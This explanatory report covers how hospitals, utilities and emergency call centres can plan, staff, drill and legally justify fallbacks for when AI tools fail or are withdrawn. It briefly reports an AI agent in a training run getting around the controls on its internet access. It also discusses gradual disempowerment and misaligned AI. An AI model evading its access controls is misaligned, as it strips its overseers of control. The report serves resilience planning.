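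Operators can deliberately shut down a service that the original fault would have left running. In May 2021, ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and kept it shut for about five days, while petrol stations ran out of fuel. The shutdown may well have been right given what the company knew, but Colonial had no way of keeping the pipeline open that it trusted enough to use.

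#### Wrong output is the hardest

Wrong output is the hardest failure to handle because operators get no signal that they need to take over. The tool responds at its usual speed and its status light stays green, so nobody uses the fallback.

Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, had provided hundreds of US hospitals with a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the tool's predictions with what had happened in about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they studied, it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Epic disputed the analysis. The tool had never gone down, so no hospital would have had a reason to start its downtime procedures. Finding the problem took a research team with records of how each patient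 had fared.

Doctors in Michigan were still checking for sepsis themselves, which limited the harm when the tool missed cases. Those misses would have been much more dangerous if a hospital had cut back on its own checks because it trusted the tool.

Staff would notice within a minute if a tool that sorts emergency calls stopped working, but a rough calculation shows that they could miss wrong output for hours. Suppose the tool sorts 300 calls an hour and starts to misjudge 2 per cent of them, or six an hour. If staff independently check one call in 20 and notice half of the errors in those calls, they will catch 6 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 0.15 errors an hour. They will take almost seven hours on average to find the first error, and by then the tool will have misjudged about 40 calls. Even then, a supervisor would probably want to see several errors before switching the tool off, because one looks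 like an ordinary slip.

Checking twice as many calls would halve the delay, but it would also use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. Even after staff find the fault, they have to go back through every call the tool sorted while it was wrong, without knowing exactly how far back to look. After an outage, by contrast, staff have a backlog but know which calls are in it.

### When many providers lose the same tool

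Suppose ten hospitals in a region each lose their AI tool for four days a year. That adds up to 40 hospital-days of outages whether they use ten different tools or all share one. If the tools are different, the outages will mostly fall on different days, and nine hospitals can usually help the tenth. But when a shared tool fails, all ten hospitals lose it at once and have nowhere to divert their patients. San Diego's ambulances could go elsewhere because the neighbouring hospitals didn't share the failed computers.

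On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of disruption in the networks of 2,232 US hospitals and found them at 759, about a third. No attacker was involved, and each hospital had probably made a sensible choice when it bought a popular product. A fault in a widely used AI model could also disrupt many hospitals at once. Because several suppliers may build products on one model, a hospital might not know that its triage tool and its neighbour's bed-planning tool depend on the same model.

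#### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

Many AI companies rent their computing power from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Amazon, the outage started in the automation that kept the internet addresses of a database service up to date. Several copies of one program ran in parallel so that updates would continue if one failed. One copy ran late and installed an old set of addresses, which another copy then deleted as out of date, leaving the service with no address. The automation could not repair the mistake, and engineers corrected it by hand after about two and a half hours.

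Recovery took roughly another 12 hours. The system that starts new virtual servers had built up such a backlog that it could not catch up, and the engineers had no established procedure for that situation. The aviation re-analysis that Woods summarises found that links between automated systems can turn a designed redundancy into a single point of failure without anyone noticing, and that finding applies here too.

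The outage affected some services that count as essential under the EU's broad list. Customers of several British banks, including Lloyds and Halifax, had trouble using their accounts online, and people also had trouble using the UK tax authority's website. There is no public evidence that the outage endangered anyone's life. The AI search service Perplexity also went offline, although nothing was wrong with its models. An essential service provider relying on an AI tool hosted in the same place would have lost it just as suddenly.

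#### AI withdrawals and pauses in 2026

The events of 2026 stemmed more from decisions about AI models than from broken equipment. The suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 lasted about 18 days, and no hospital, utility or other essential service is publicly known to have reduced its service as a result. The length of the suspension is still useful for planning, because staff can't sustain double shifts for two and a half weeks. A provider might switch to a different model in that time, an option the Ukrainian companies with ruined equipment didn't have, but it would need to test the replacement before relying on it for alarms or patient care.

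In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave some of them, including the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. There is no public evidence that an essential service failed as a result. Still, a provider of essential services can lose a working tool for reasons unrelated to its own operations. Six months would be enough to train staff or change suppliers, but an order to stop immediately would require a fallback that was already in place.

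In September 2026, OpenAI found that an agent in a training run had got around the controls on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Tool use means letting a model act through other software, such as by running a program or searching a database. Without it, an assistant could still answer questions but could not look up the current state of a pump or change a setting. Most press reports described the announcement as a pause in training, and it is unclear whether any customers lost a feature they were using. No essential service is known to have been affected.

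The lack of reported harm is only mildly reassuring, because service providers seldom publish which models they use, and a control room that managed without its AI assistant for two weeks would have little reason to tell anyone. The simplest explanation is probably that few essential services depended heavily on these particular models in 2026. If so, we could infer very little about what would happen if many of them did.

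### A small and unusual sample

All of these cases became well known because something dramatic happened, so they can't show how often services lose their automation or how often people take over successfully. Uneventful takeovers rarely make the news, which could make fallbacks look worse than they are. But the bias could also run the other way, because the Ukrainian and Norwegian cases became famous partly for how well people coped, and companies that handled an attack badly are less likely to invite journalists into their control rooms.

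The cases also come mostly from cyberattacks, which tend to disable many systems at once and leave people unsure what they can trust. Losing a single AI tool would often be less disruptive. But the conventional software in these cases had mostly carried out or recorded decisions that people already knew how to make. Doctors can still diagnose patients when a hospital loses its records system. If an AI tool had been making part of the diagnosis for ten years, staff would have to take over some of the judgement as well as the paperwork, and none of these cases tested whether they could.

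## How can a service provider build and test a fallback?

To build a fallback, a service provider lists what its AI tool does, then decides how much of the service must continue without it, when people take over and who may order the switch. The provider then gets those people what they will need, trains them, rehearses with the AI off and plans how to bring it back. An invented emergency call centre illustrates these steps below. Cybersecurity agencies already recommend several of these steps.

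### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK helped write it.

The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails and overlook safety information that the AI misses. They suggest training people to check the AI against a separate source, such as a voltage reading or their own senses. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

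Some of the advice applies before a provider buys a product. The provider should ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. The contract should specify when AI features can be disabled and leave that decision to the provider. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

In Section 4.1, on oversight, the agencies recommend that a provider first list every AI component and everything that relies on one, then log inputs and outputs and set thresholds for safe behaviour. They are most cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. For such AI, they recommend using safety thresholds, separate sensors or changes in the equipment's state to determine when a person steps in. They also want providers to know in which situations the AI gives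 bad results and what share of its alarms are false.

Adding AI to a control network creates new ways for the whole system to fail. The agencies therefore want providers to cover these failures in their existing safety and incident procedures, and to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI (Section 4.2, on failsafe mechanisms). The procedures should cover attacks on the AI as well as breakdowns.

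This is sound advice, but section 4.2 is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't help a provider work out how many people it needs, how long they should be able to keep the service running or how often they should practise. The agencies also expect that involving people in decisions will keep them trained for an emergency. That seems optimistic if they mostly just approve the AI's recommendations.

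### List the tool's jobs and set a minimum

Suppose an emergency call centre receives 120 calls an hour. Its AI tool listens to each call, suggests the next question, proposes a priority and fills in the form. Something similar already exists. NHS 24, which runs Scotland's urgent care phone line and takes around two million calls a year, has given its call handlers an AI "reasoning engine", according to ITPro's *Upgrading mission-critical services with AI, without causing disruption*. The figures in this example are not NHS 24's.

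Whoever lists the tool's jobs should sit through a few shifts, because a tool often ends up being used for work that nobody formally assigned to it. In this centre, it also translates for callers who don't speak English and flags addresses that don't exist. For each job, the centre needs a person or a simpler tool to take over, or a decision to do without. A telephone interpreting service can translate, an ordinary map database can check addresses, and printed cards can remind staff which questions to ask. The centre can do without neat summaries during an outage.

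The centre then sets its minimum service level. For utilities, ASD's ACSC (2026) recommends identifying the customers that other people depend on most and basing the target on their needs, such as megawatts of power or millions of gallons of water a day. The call centre's minimum could be to answer all 120 calls an hour, get a location and a number to call back, recognise when someone may die within minutes, and stay on the line for those calls. It could delay advice on less urgent problems, such as a sprained ankle.

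### Decide when to switch off, and who decides

An outage trigger is easy to write down, such as having handlers pick up the cards if the tool hasn't responded for 30 seconds. Withdrawal of the tool is another trigger, and it can result from an order aimed at somebody else. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in 2026, the company couldn't separate them from its American users and had to disable access for everyone.

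The provider also needs a trigger for suspected wrong output, which means someone has to check the tool's output regularly. Suppose a reviewer listens to 12 randomly chosen calls an hour and sets a priority for each without seeing the tool's. At five minutes a call, this fills one person's whole shift. The reviewer normally disagrees with the tool on 5 per cent of calls, and a serious fault would raise that to 25 per cent.

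| Disagreements in one hour that trigger a takeover | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 days | 1.6 hours |
| 4 or more | 19 days | 2.8 hours |

Neither threshold is very good. The lower one would interrupt the service every other day for no reason, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The higher one lets a serious fault continue for almost three hours on average, or about 340 calls. The centre could use both, hiding the tool's suggested priorities and having the reviewer check more calls after three disagreements, then switching the tool off after four. ASD's ACSC recommends a similar gradual approach to isolating a control network from the outside. In its invented example, an electricity company sets the trigger for each step in advance, starting with blocking remote workers and ending with completely isolating its vital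 systems.

Counting disagreements will also miss some failures. If a caller describes symptoms of a stroke but the screen suggests a migraine, the handler should be able to act without waiting for the hourly total.

A 2026 proposal for chemical plants, which came with the invented distillation-column exercise described earlier, divides authority sensibly. Operators at the console can declare an AI emergency themselves when they see a trigger. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off, and security staff investigate but cannot veto urgent safety decisions. In the call centre, any handler could stop using the tool on their own call, and the shift supervisor could switch it off for the whole room. Neither should need permission from the supplier or the IT department, because getting it might take an hour.

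### Keep the fallback out of the tool's reach

For years, hospitals have had to plan for losing their electronic records, and much of what they have learned applies here. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the US government's health IT office, recommends keeping paper forms ready and having a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the failed computers. In the call centre, the caller's number and location should reach the screen straight from the telephone network, without passing through the AI tool. Every desk should have the question cards, and dispatchers need a radio or a separate phone line to the ambulances.

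Some connections between systems are harder to find. ASD's ACSC says control systems often share services with ordinary office networks, including login, storage, backups and clocks. A handler might turn to the old call screen and find that it rejects every password, because it checks them with a server that went down along with the AI. ASD's ACSC also recommends keeping a secure paper copy of the plan for isolating systems, since staff may not be able to open a plan stored on the failed network.

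A second AI supplier can fail at the same time as the first. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages that started within about an hour and a half of each other and lasted roughly two to four hours, according to ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*. A call centre that paid for both Claude and ChatGPT could have lost both that morning. SpaceX said that a failure at its Memphis computing centre had affected Grok, xAI's assistant, and other companies that use the site. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. Some people speculated that OpenAI then struggled because users of the other two had switched to it, but this is unconfirmed.

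BCS's *Availability* (2026), a paper from the British professional body for computing, suggests designing reduced modes for AI services, such as a smaller model, stored answers or read-only access. A small model on the centre's own computers could keep suggesting questions during an internet outage. The centre would still need the cards for times when the small model is wrong.

### Find the people

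The number of people needed depends on how much work arrives and how busy each person can be:

People = calls per hour × minutes per call ÷ 60 ÷ share of time busy

With the AI tool, a call takes four minutes, so 120 calls an hour create eight hours of work. If handlers are busy 80 per cent of the time, the centre needs ten of them. Without the tool, a call takes nine minutes, though managers could prepare a shortened script that cuts this to six.

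| Way of working | Minutes per call | People needed | Callers who find everyone busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI tool | 4 | 10 | 41% |
| Full script, no AI | 9 | 23 | 19% |
| Short script, no AI | 6 | 15 | 32% |

The last column comes from a standard queueing model in which calls arrive at random. A larger team is less likely to have everyone on a call at once, so fewer callers have to wait even though each handler is about as busy. With 15 people, the short script wouldn't keep callers waiting longer than on an ordinary day, but handlers wouldn't have time to ask some of their usual questions.

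Handlers using the short script can't save time on the worst calls. If one caller in ten needs 15 minutes of coaching through chest compressions, the other nine calls must average five minutes to bring the average down to six. Handlers might drop questions about medical history, skip advice for minor injuries and stop checking back with people who are waiting. With fewer answers, they will be less sure how serious a case is, and when in doubt, it is safer to send an ambulance quickly. If the share of top-priority calls rises from 30 to 40 per cent, crews get 12 more urgent jobs every hour. Saving three minutes a call therefore adds work for the ambulance service, which may have no crews to spare. Handlers will also miss some less obvious emergencies, such as a heart attack that feels like indigestion. Doctors should test the script on recorded calls before the centre needs it, and reject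 it if handlers would miss too many of these emergencies.

The centre still has to find five more people quickly. Ten handlers using the short script can take only 100 calls an hour, so the backlog grows by 20 calls an hour until help arrives. The reviewer can start taking calls, since the tool they were checking is already off. A trainer and a deputy supervisor can also help if they have stayed in practice at taking calls, while the shift supervisor keeps running the room. These 13 people can take 130 calls an hour and just about keep up. Two more people on call at home bring the team to 15.

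This works for an evening, but if demand stays at 120 calls around the clock, five extra seats would take 840 hours of work a week, or 21 full-time jobs. The 13 extra seats for the full script would take about 55 jobs. Cancelling leave and training courses covers the first few days. After that, the centre needs a paid reserve of former handlers who still work an occasional shift, or a neighbouring centre that can take some of its calls and doesn't use the same AI tool.

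All of these people need training in the fallback itself. BCS notes that in some of the longest computer outages, staff who hadn't been trained for the situation made things worse, and their mistakes took days to undo. They also need practice at doubting the tool. In *Singapore's AI roll-out needs a 'disagreement drill'*, a letter to the *Business Times*, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky proposes a ten-minute exercise in which staff get a convincing AI answer with one serious mistake in it. They have to find the authoritative source, explain what harm the mistake could do and show how they would stop it. The employer repeats the exercise a month later and records how many people catch the mistake without a hint. Tsipursky offers no results, but the exercise is short enough to try.

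### Rehearse with the AI off

The 2026 chemical-plant proposal would require a plant to show in a rehearsal that it can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, with its current staff and within agreed error limits. The plant would measure how long operators take to stabilize the unit by hand (30 minutes is the suggested example), how many errors they make without the AI, and what share of them have taken part in a drill. The only exercise in the proposal is invented, so there is no evidence from a real plant that the target is achievable or that plants which met it would do better in an emergency.

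The proposal gives no reason for the 72-hour figure, but three days is a useful length. It covers six 12-hour shifts, so the night crews get tested, people get tired, and each crew has to hand over to the next without the AI's summary. A two-hour morning drill tests none of this. For the call centre, three days on the short script would add 360 hours of work.

Three days may still be too short, since CISA advises infrastructure companies to prepare to run their vital systems in isolation "for weeks to months" in case of a conflict, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Cutting a control network off from the outside also cuts it off from any AI tool in the cloud, so planning for isolation partly means planning to work without AI. The 72-hour test also suits some essential services better than it suits chemical plants, which can usually shut down safely if they fail it.

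#### What drills have found

No essential service appears to have published results from a drill in which it switched off an AI tool it normally relies on. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals that stage mock emergencies in their own wards.

Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, ran 18 mock emergencies in the trauma area of a busy Canadian emergency department. Staff knew about 13 of them beforehand, while the other five interrupted a normal shift. Each lasted about 30 minutes and involved a team of seven, mostly with real equipment and medicines. An observer recorded hidden faults, such as missing equipment or problems with medicines, and found 14 in the 13 announced drills and five in the five unannounced ones, about one per drill in both cases.

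An announced drill may be just as good as an unannounced one for finding faults in equipment and procedures, because a missing tube would be missing in either case. A call centre could likewise use an announced drill to discover that its question cards are three years out of date.

Announced drills are much less useful for measuring how well people cope. Staff read the procedure the night before, and managers pick a quiet day and tend to assign their best people. Everyone also knows the AI is about to fail, so the drill doesn't test whether they would notice. Unannounced drills can still overstate performance. In *Inhospital cardiac arrest*, a study of unannounced drills, staff were late to start chest compressions, call the emergency team and use the defibrillator. The researchers warn that performance in real emergencies may be even worse, because participants had been told a study was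 under way, though not when or where the drills would happen.

Passing a few drills is also weak evidence that a team can take over reliably. A team that fails one takeover in ten would still pass ten drills in a row about 35 per cent of the time. A single failed drill is more informative, because it shows that the plan doesn't work under those conditions. Passing drills doesn't show that the public is safer either. *Delivering interventions to reduce the global burden of stillbirths*, an older review, found four studies of emergency drills in maternity care. One, in Beirut, uncovered problems with supplies and hospital policy, but none of the four reported whether fewer babies died.

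#### Practising without hurting anyone

A drill can harm the people the service is meant to protect. Truchot and colleagues counted patients who left the emergency department without being seen. In the six hours after a drill, an average of 8.4 patients left if the drill was unannounced and about 4.4 if it was announced. But in the six hours before the drills, the averages were already 3.8 and 0.8, so most of the gap existed before the drills began. The unannounced drills took place later in the morning, when the department may have been busier. Numbers rose after both kinds of drill, but without ordinary days for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise the drills caused.

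The hospital also had rules for calling off a drill. It cancelled four of the nine unannounced drills it had planned, two because there were too few nurses and two because the nurses, worn out by the pandemic, refused to take part. Cancelling was probably right for the patients, but it meant the drills never tested the department on its worst days, when a real failure would do the most harm.

Providers can do much of their practice away from the live service. TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live* describes an exercise for television engineers set just before the evening news. An AI summary confidently attributes a problem to a clock failure and recommends restarting network equipment. The monitoring data don't support this, and the trainee has to find the actual fault. The drill takes 40 minutes and runs around a table or on test equipment, never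 on a live broadcast. A call centre could do the same with recorded calls, including some where the tool's suggestion is wrong.

Eventually the centre has to test the fallback on live calls. It could start with one handler working without the tool for an hour while the tool runs silently and the reviewer watches for anything missed. Next, the whole room could work without the tool at a quiet time. At 40 calls an hour, the full script takes eight people without AI instead of four with it, so the centre can bring in four extra people beforehand and avoid using a short script. The supervisor should decide in advance what would end the drill, such as three callers waiting at once, and be able to turn the tool back on within seconds.

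A quiet-hour drill tests skill and equipment but not whether the centre can find enough people at its busiest. To test that, the centre can leave the AI running, call in the reserve without warning on a busy evening, and count who turns up and how fast. ASD's ACSC recommends periodically isolating all the vital systems together, because a test of one or a few may not reveal everything they depend on. For example, the old call screen and the radio console share a login server, which won't cause trouble until somebody disconnects both together.

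### Bring the AI back as an adviser

A tool that is responding again may still give wrong answers. The chemical-plant proposal requires the plant to first find the root cause, check the data and the model, and formally approve the AI's return. The AI then returns only as an adviser, while people keep running the unit and compare its recommendations with their own decisions. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* notes that a working AI service also depends on its prompts, settings, reference data and connections to outside software. Any of these could have changed during the outage. The supplier may also have replaced the model, in which case the centre's earlier tests provide little evidence about the new one.

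In the call centre, handlers would set each call's priority before seeing the tool's suggestion. If one call in ten is life-threatening, the centre gets 12 an hour and needs 25 hours to collect 300. Even if the tool recognises all 300, a common statistical rule puts its true miss rate at up to about 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent, which is one missed emergency every eight hours or so. The centre would need its extra staff for all of those 25 hours, because handlers who make every decision themselves are no faster than they were during the outage. Tired managers will want to skip this stage. Testing the tool on recorded calls shortens it, though recordings won't include whatever unusual conditions caused the failure.

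### When someone attacks the fallback

Any fallback that lets staff bypass the AI tool also gives attackers another way to control the service. In 2015, attackers blacked out part of Ukraine by opening breakers with the operators' own controls. Similarly, anyone who obtains an emergency password, or can reach a local switch or the dial on a chlorine pump, has the same control over that equipment as the staff.

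An attacker could also try to cause a takeover by phoning the supervisor, claiming to be from the AI supplier and saying that the tool has been compromised. This might move the whole centre onto its slowest way of working in five minutes. ONC recommends training hospital staff to recognise fraudulent callers who ask for passwords, and the same training would help here. The supervisor should hang up and ring the supplier back on a number from the paper plan. Corrupting the data that the reviewer uses could have a similar effect, which is one reason for the reviewer to listen to the actual calls.

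Locks and second signatures make misuse harder, but they also slow down staff who legitimately need to take over from the AI. In the chlorine example earlier, the waterworks had a margin of ten minutes. If fetching the dosing room key from a gatehouse adds six minutes, only four are left. A limit built into the equipment avoids this delay. If the pump physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose, the operator can set it by hand immediately, and an intruder or a panicking colleague can do much less harm. For the same reason, independent safety systems should stay on when people take over.

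Staff can misuse manual control too, sometimes with good intentions. Bainbridge describes a plant where night operators switched to manual when no manager was around. A provider should log every takeover and ask staff about it afterwards. But if it punishes them for switching off a tool that turns out to have been working, they will hesitate to step in when a tool fails.

The risks grow the longer a service runs in isolation. ASD's ACSC warns that isolated systems miss security updates and that outside experts can see less of their activity. Staff also start carrying data in and out on memory sticks, which can bring in malicious software, and the machines that scan those sticks may be out of date. A provider that plans to run in isolation for weeks therefore needs a safe way to bring in updates, and should also practise using it.

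## Will service providers keep the ability to take over, and does the law require it?

Many service providers will probably let their ability to take over from AI tools decline unless someone makes them keep it, because they pay for the fallback while other people get most of the benefit. The law only partly corrects this. AI rules mostly require that people can override or stop a tool, and continuity rules mostly require a plan. Hardly any rules require a provider to prove it can run the service without its AI.

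### Why a rarely used reserve gets cut

Suppose a fallback costs a provider 1 million a year in staff, training and equipment. It would prevent an outage that has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. The outage would cost society 100 million, of which the provider would bear 20 million. These figures are invented.

| | Provider | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the fallback | 1 million | 1 million |
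| Expected yearly saving | 2% × 20 = 0.4 million | 2% × 100 = 2 million |
| Yearly gain or loss | −0.6 million | +1 million |
| Chance of an outage at which the fallback pays for itself | 5% | 1% |

If the yearly chance of an outage is between 1 and 5 per cent, the provider saves money by cutting a fallback that society would want it to keep. The provider may therefore cut it even if nobody there is greedy or careless.

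Managers' short tenures add to the problem. A manager who cuts the fallback and leaves after five years has a 90 per cent chance (0.98⁵) of never facing the outage, and can take credit for saving 5 million. The cuts also tend to be small, and ordinary service looks the same after each one. A provider might switch its AI-off drill from every year to every second year, then the next year not replace an operator who retires.

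The calculation omits several reasons to keep a fallback. A provider with a fallback can stop a suspect tool on weaker evidence, and having the fallback makes a general shutdown of AI slightly less harmful. Outages also become more expensive as staff forget how to work without the tool, so the 100 million is likely to grow. Rebuilding a fallback may cost far more than keeping one.

Other omissions weaken the case for the fallback. The calculation assumes that the fallback always works. If it works half the time, society's expected saving falls to 1 million a year, which only just covers the cost. The same money might also prevent more harm if the provider spent it on replacing old pipes. And nobody knows whether the 2 per cent figure is right, especially for a tool that the provider installed only two years ago. The calculation shows who gains and who pays, but a provider couldn't use it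 to decide whether a particular fallback is worthwhile.

### From one control room to a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a much broader argument, in which competition moves one function after another to AI until people have little influence left over their own societies. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing.
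2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most tasks, companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments.
3. Once the systems no longer need human work, people lose their wages and much of their bargaining power.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

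This can happen without any AI seeking power or anyone choosing the result. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that can neglect their citizens because they live on oil revenue. They think it could become irreversible and might end in human extinction.

The step that bears most directly on fallbacks is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. A utility that expects AI to run its network in five years has little reason to start training operators who need five years to become good. If the AI arrives late or disappoints, the utility will also be short of skilled operators.

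#### Reasons to doubt the ending

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a short blog post, calls the argument by Kulveit and colleagues one of the smarter ones of its kind but is far from convinced by it. The post questions whether humans were ever in control, finds no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, and expects widespread ownership of AI, with many checks and balances. The objection about collusion doesn't apply, because the argument relies on ordinary incentives instead. For example, ten water companies can each cut their own fallback without coordinating.

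*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives a more detailed critique. It argues that if human labour loses its value, the income will go to the owners of capital, who will still be people, so a few people holding most of the power is more likely than everyone losing it. For everyone to lose power, AI systems would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that they don't reliably do what people want. The notes include a guess that universal disempowerment without misalignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

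The notes also suggest dealing with the problem as it emerges, since gradual change gives people time to understand it. That works for visible changes such as falling wages, which appear in official statistics. But the loss of a fallback shows up only in a drill or an outage, and training new operators then takes years. The notes also suggest that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That may be true, but even well-aligned AI stops working when its data centre loses power.

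Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as developing by its own logic while society passively adapts. Jedlička adds that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, politics and conflict. The paper borrows a comparison from the book *War and Technology*: technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. This is a fair criticism of any confident forecast, although Jedlička names mechanisms of resistance without estimating how strong they are. Resistance does occur. The US Naval Academy brought back celestial navigation, and Norsk Hydro's head of communications accepted that some of its manual controls were worth restoring. But Hydro reconsidered only after an attack, and a provider can't count on a warning that mild.

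A provider can lose its fallback just because of the sum in the table, even in a society that otherwise keeps AI firmly under control. The case for requiring fallbacks therefore doesn't depend on who is right about humanity as a whole.

Essential services are in one respect easier to protect than Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests. They expect rules that limit AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. That incentive is weaker where every customer has to pay for the fallback and no rival can offer a cheaper service without one. A water company usually has no competitor, and in many countries a regulator sets its prices. The pressure to cut the fallback comes from budgets, price limits and shareholders, and a regulator can relieve much of it by letting the company charge customers for the fallback.

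### When giving up the manual way was safe

Societies have abandoned manual alternatives before without regretting it. Telephone companies once employed hundreds of thousands of operators to connect calls by plugging cords into switchboards. Automatic exchanges gradually replaced them, and no telephone company now keeps operators in reserve. Requiring companies to do so would make little sense, since the operators could connect only a tiny share of today's calls.

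Several conditions made this change safe:

- Companies converted one exchange at a time over many decades, so they had years of experience with automatic switching before the last switchboards closed.
- A broken exchange cut off a town or a district, and the rest of the country could still make calls.
- The companies employed engineers who understood the equipment and could repair it on site.
- Nobody had a reason to turn off working exchanges everywhere at once.
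- Most callers could wait a few hours or send a message some other way.

Failures spread further once software controlled the exchanges. On 15 January 1990, a fault in one of AT&T's long-distance switches triggered a bug that all 114 switches shared. The switches repeatedly disabled each other for about nine hours, and tens of millions of calls failed. Switchboard operators wouldn't have been much use. It helped that local calls still worked, that some callers could use a rival long-distance company, and that AT&T's own engineers could stabilise the network the same day.

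A provider can safely give up a manual skill if something else can do the same job in an emergency. A small pump optimiser that a water company owns, understands and can repair might meet these conditions after some years. A tool built on a large model in a distant data centre would fail most of them, however accurate it was, because neighbouring companies may use the same model, nobody on site can repair it, and a government or the supplier may withdraw it overnight.

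### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. It calls the company that supplies the AI the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer", so a waterworks operator would normally be a deployer. The duties below apply to AI that the Act classes as high-risk. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, is 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under product laws, such as those on medical devices.

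#### Article 14: people must be able to stop it

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

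This covers overriding and stopping thoroughly. But the oversight applies to AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", and a takeover starts when that period ends. The phrase about halting safely describes the state of the AI system, so a court might well reject the argument that a tool running a grid hasn't halted safely if the power goes out.

#### Article 15: a backup is optional

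*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Suppliers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Neither is mandatory, so a supplier can comply in some other way. A second copy of the same model would seem to count as redundancy, even though it would repeat the first copy's mistakes. The clause is about keeping the AI working, so it doesn't require staff who can work without it.

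#### Article 26: a duty to switch off, but not to carry on

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This means competence at overseeing the system, which isn't the same as being able to do the work the system does. The Act lets deployers decide how to organise their own staff and resources for this.

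Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A water company could therefore be legally required to switch off its dosing tool, but the same article does not require it to be able to dose the water afterwards. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is more useful for a takeover because the logs would help staff find out which outputs were wrong.

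As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, even in critical infrastructure.

#### Many tools fall outside

The high-risk category is also narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that AI in a utility counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component", which must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. Tools that only inform, support or optimise don't count. A government must also have designated the organisation using the tool as critical, so the same tool in a small water company without that designation wouldn't qualify.

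The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes AI that adjusts traffic lights or measures pressure in a drinking-water network as high-risk. Tools that forecast electricity demand or warn a grid control centre of an approaching outage are not high-risk. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it only informs the decisions of an operator who checks the anomalies. An alarm tool like EPRI's could plausibly fall into either category.

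The Commission's reasons for excluding some tools are more troubling than where it draws the line, because those reasons can stop being true. It excludes one traffic tool partly because "traffic systems can function without it", and gives similar reasons for the outage warnings and for a maintenance tool. A service may well be able to run without such a tool when the provider installs it, but may no longer be able to after ten years of reliance and staff cuts, and nobody has to check. Tools that the guidelines exclude as dispensable could therefore become essential without ever coming under the Act's oversight rules.

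According to McCann FitzGerald, even high-risk systems are exempt if they were in use before 2 December 2027 and their design doesn't change significantly afterwards, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A private utility that installs a tool before the December 2027 cutoff may never have to comply.

Emergency services are better covered. The Act separately lists AI that prioritises emergency calls, dispatches ambulances or triages emergency patients as high-risk, so the invented call centre's tool would qualify. The centre would need a way to override the tool, but the Act wouldn't require it to keep question cards or extra staff.

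### Laws about keeping the service running

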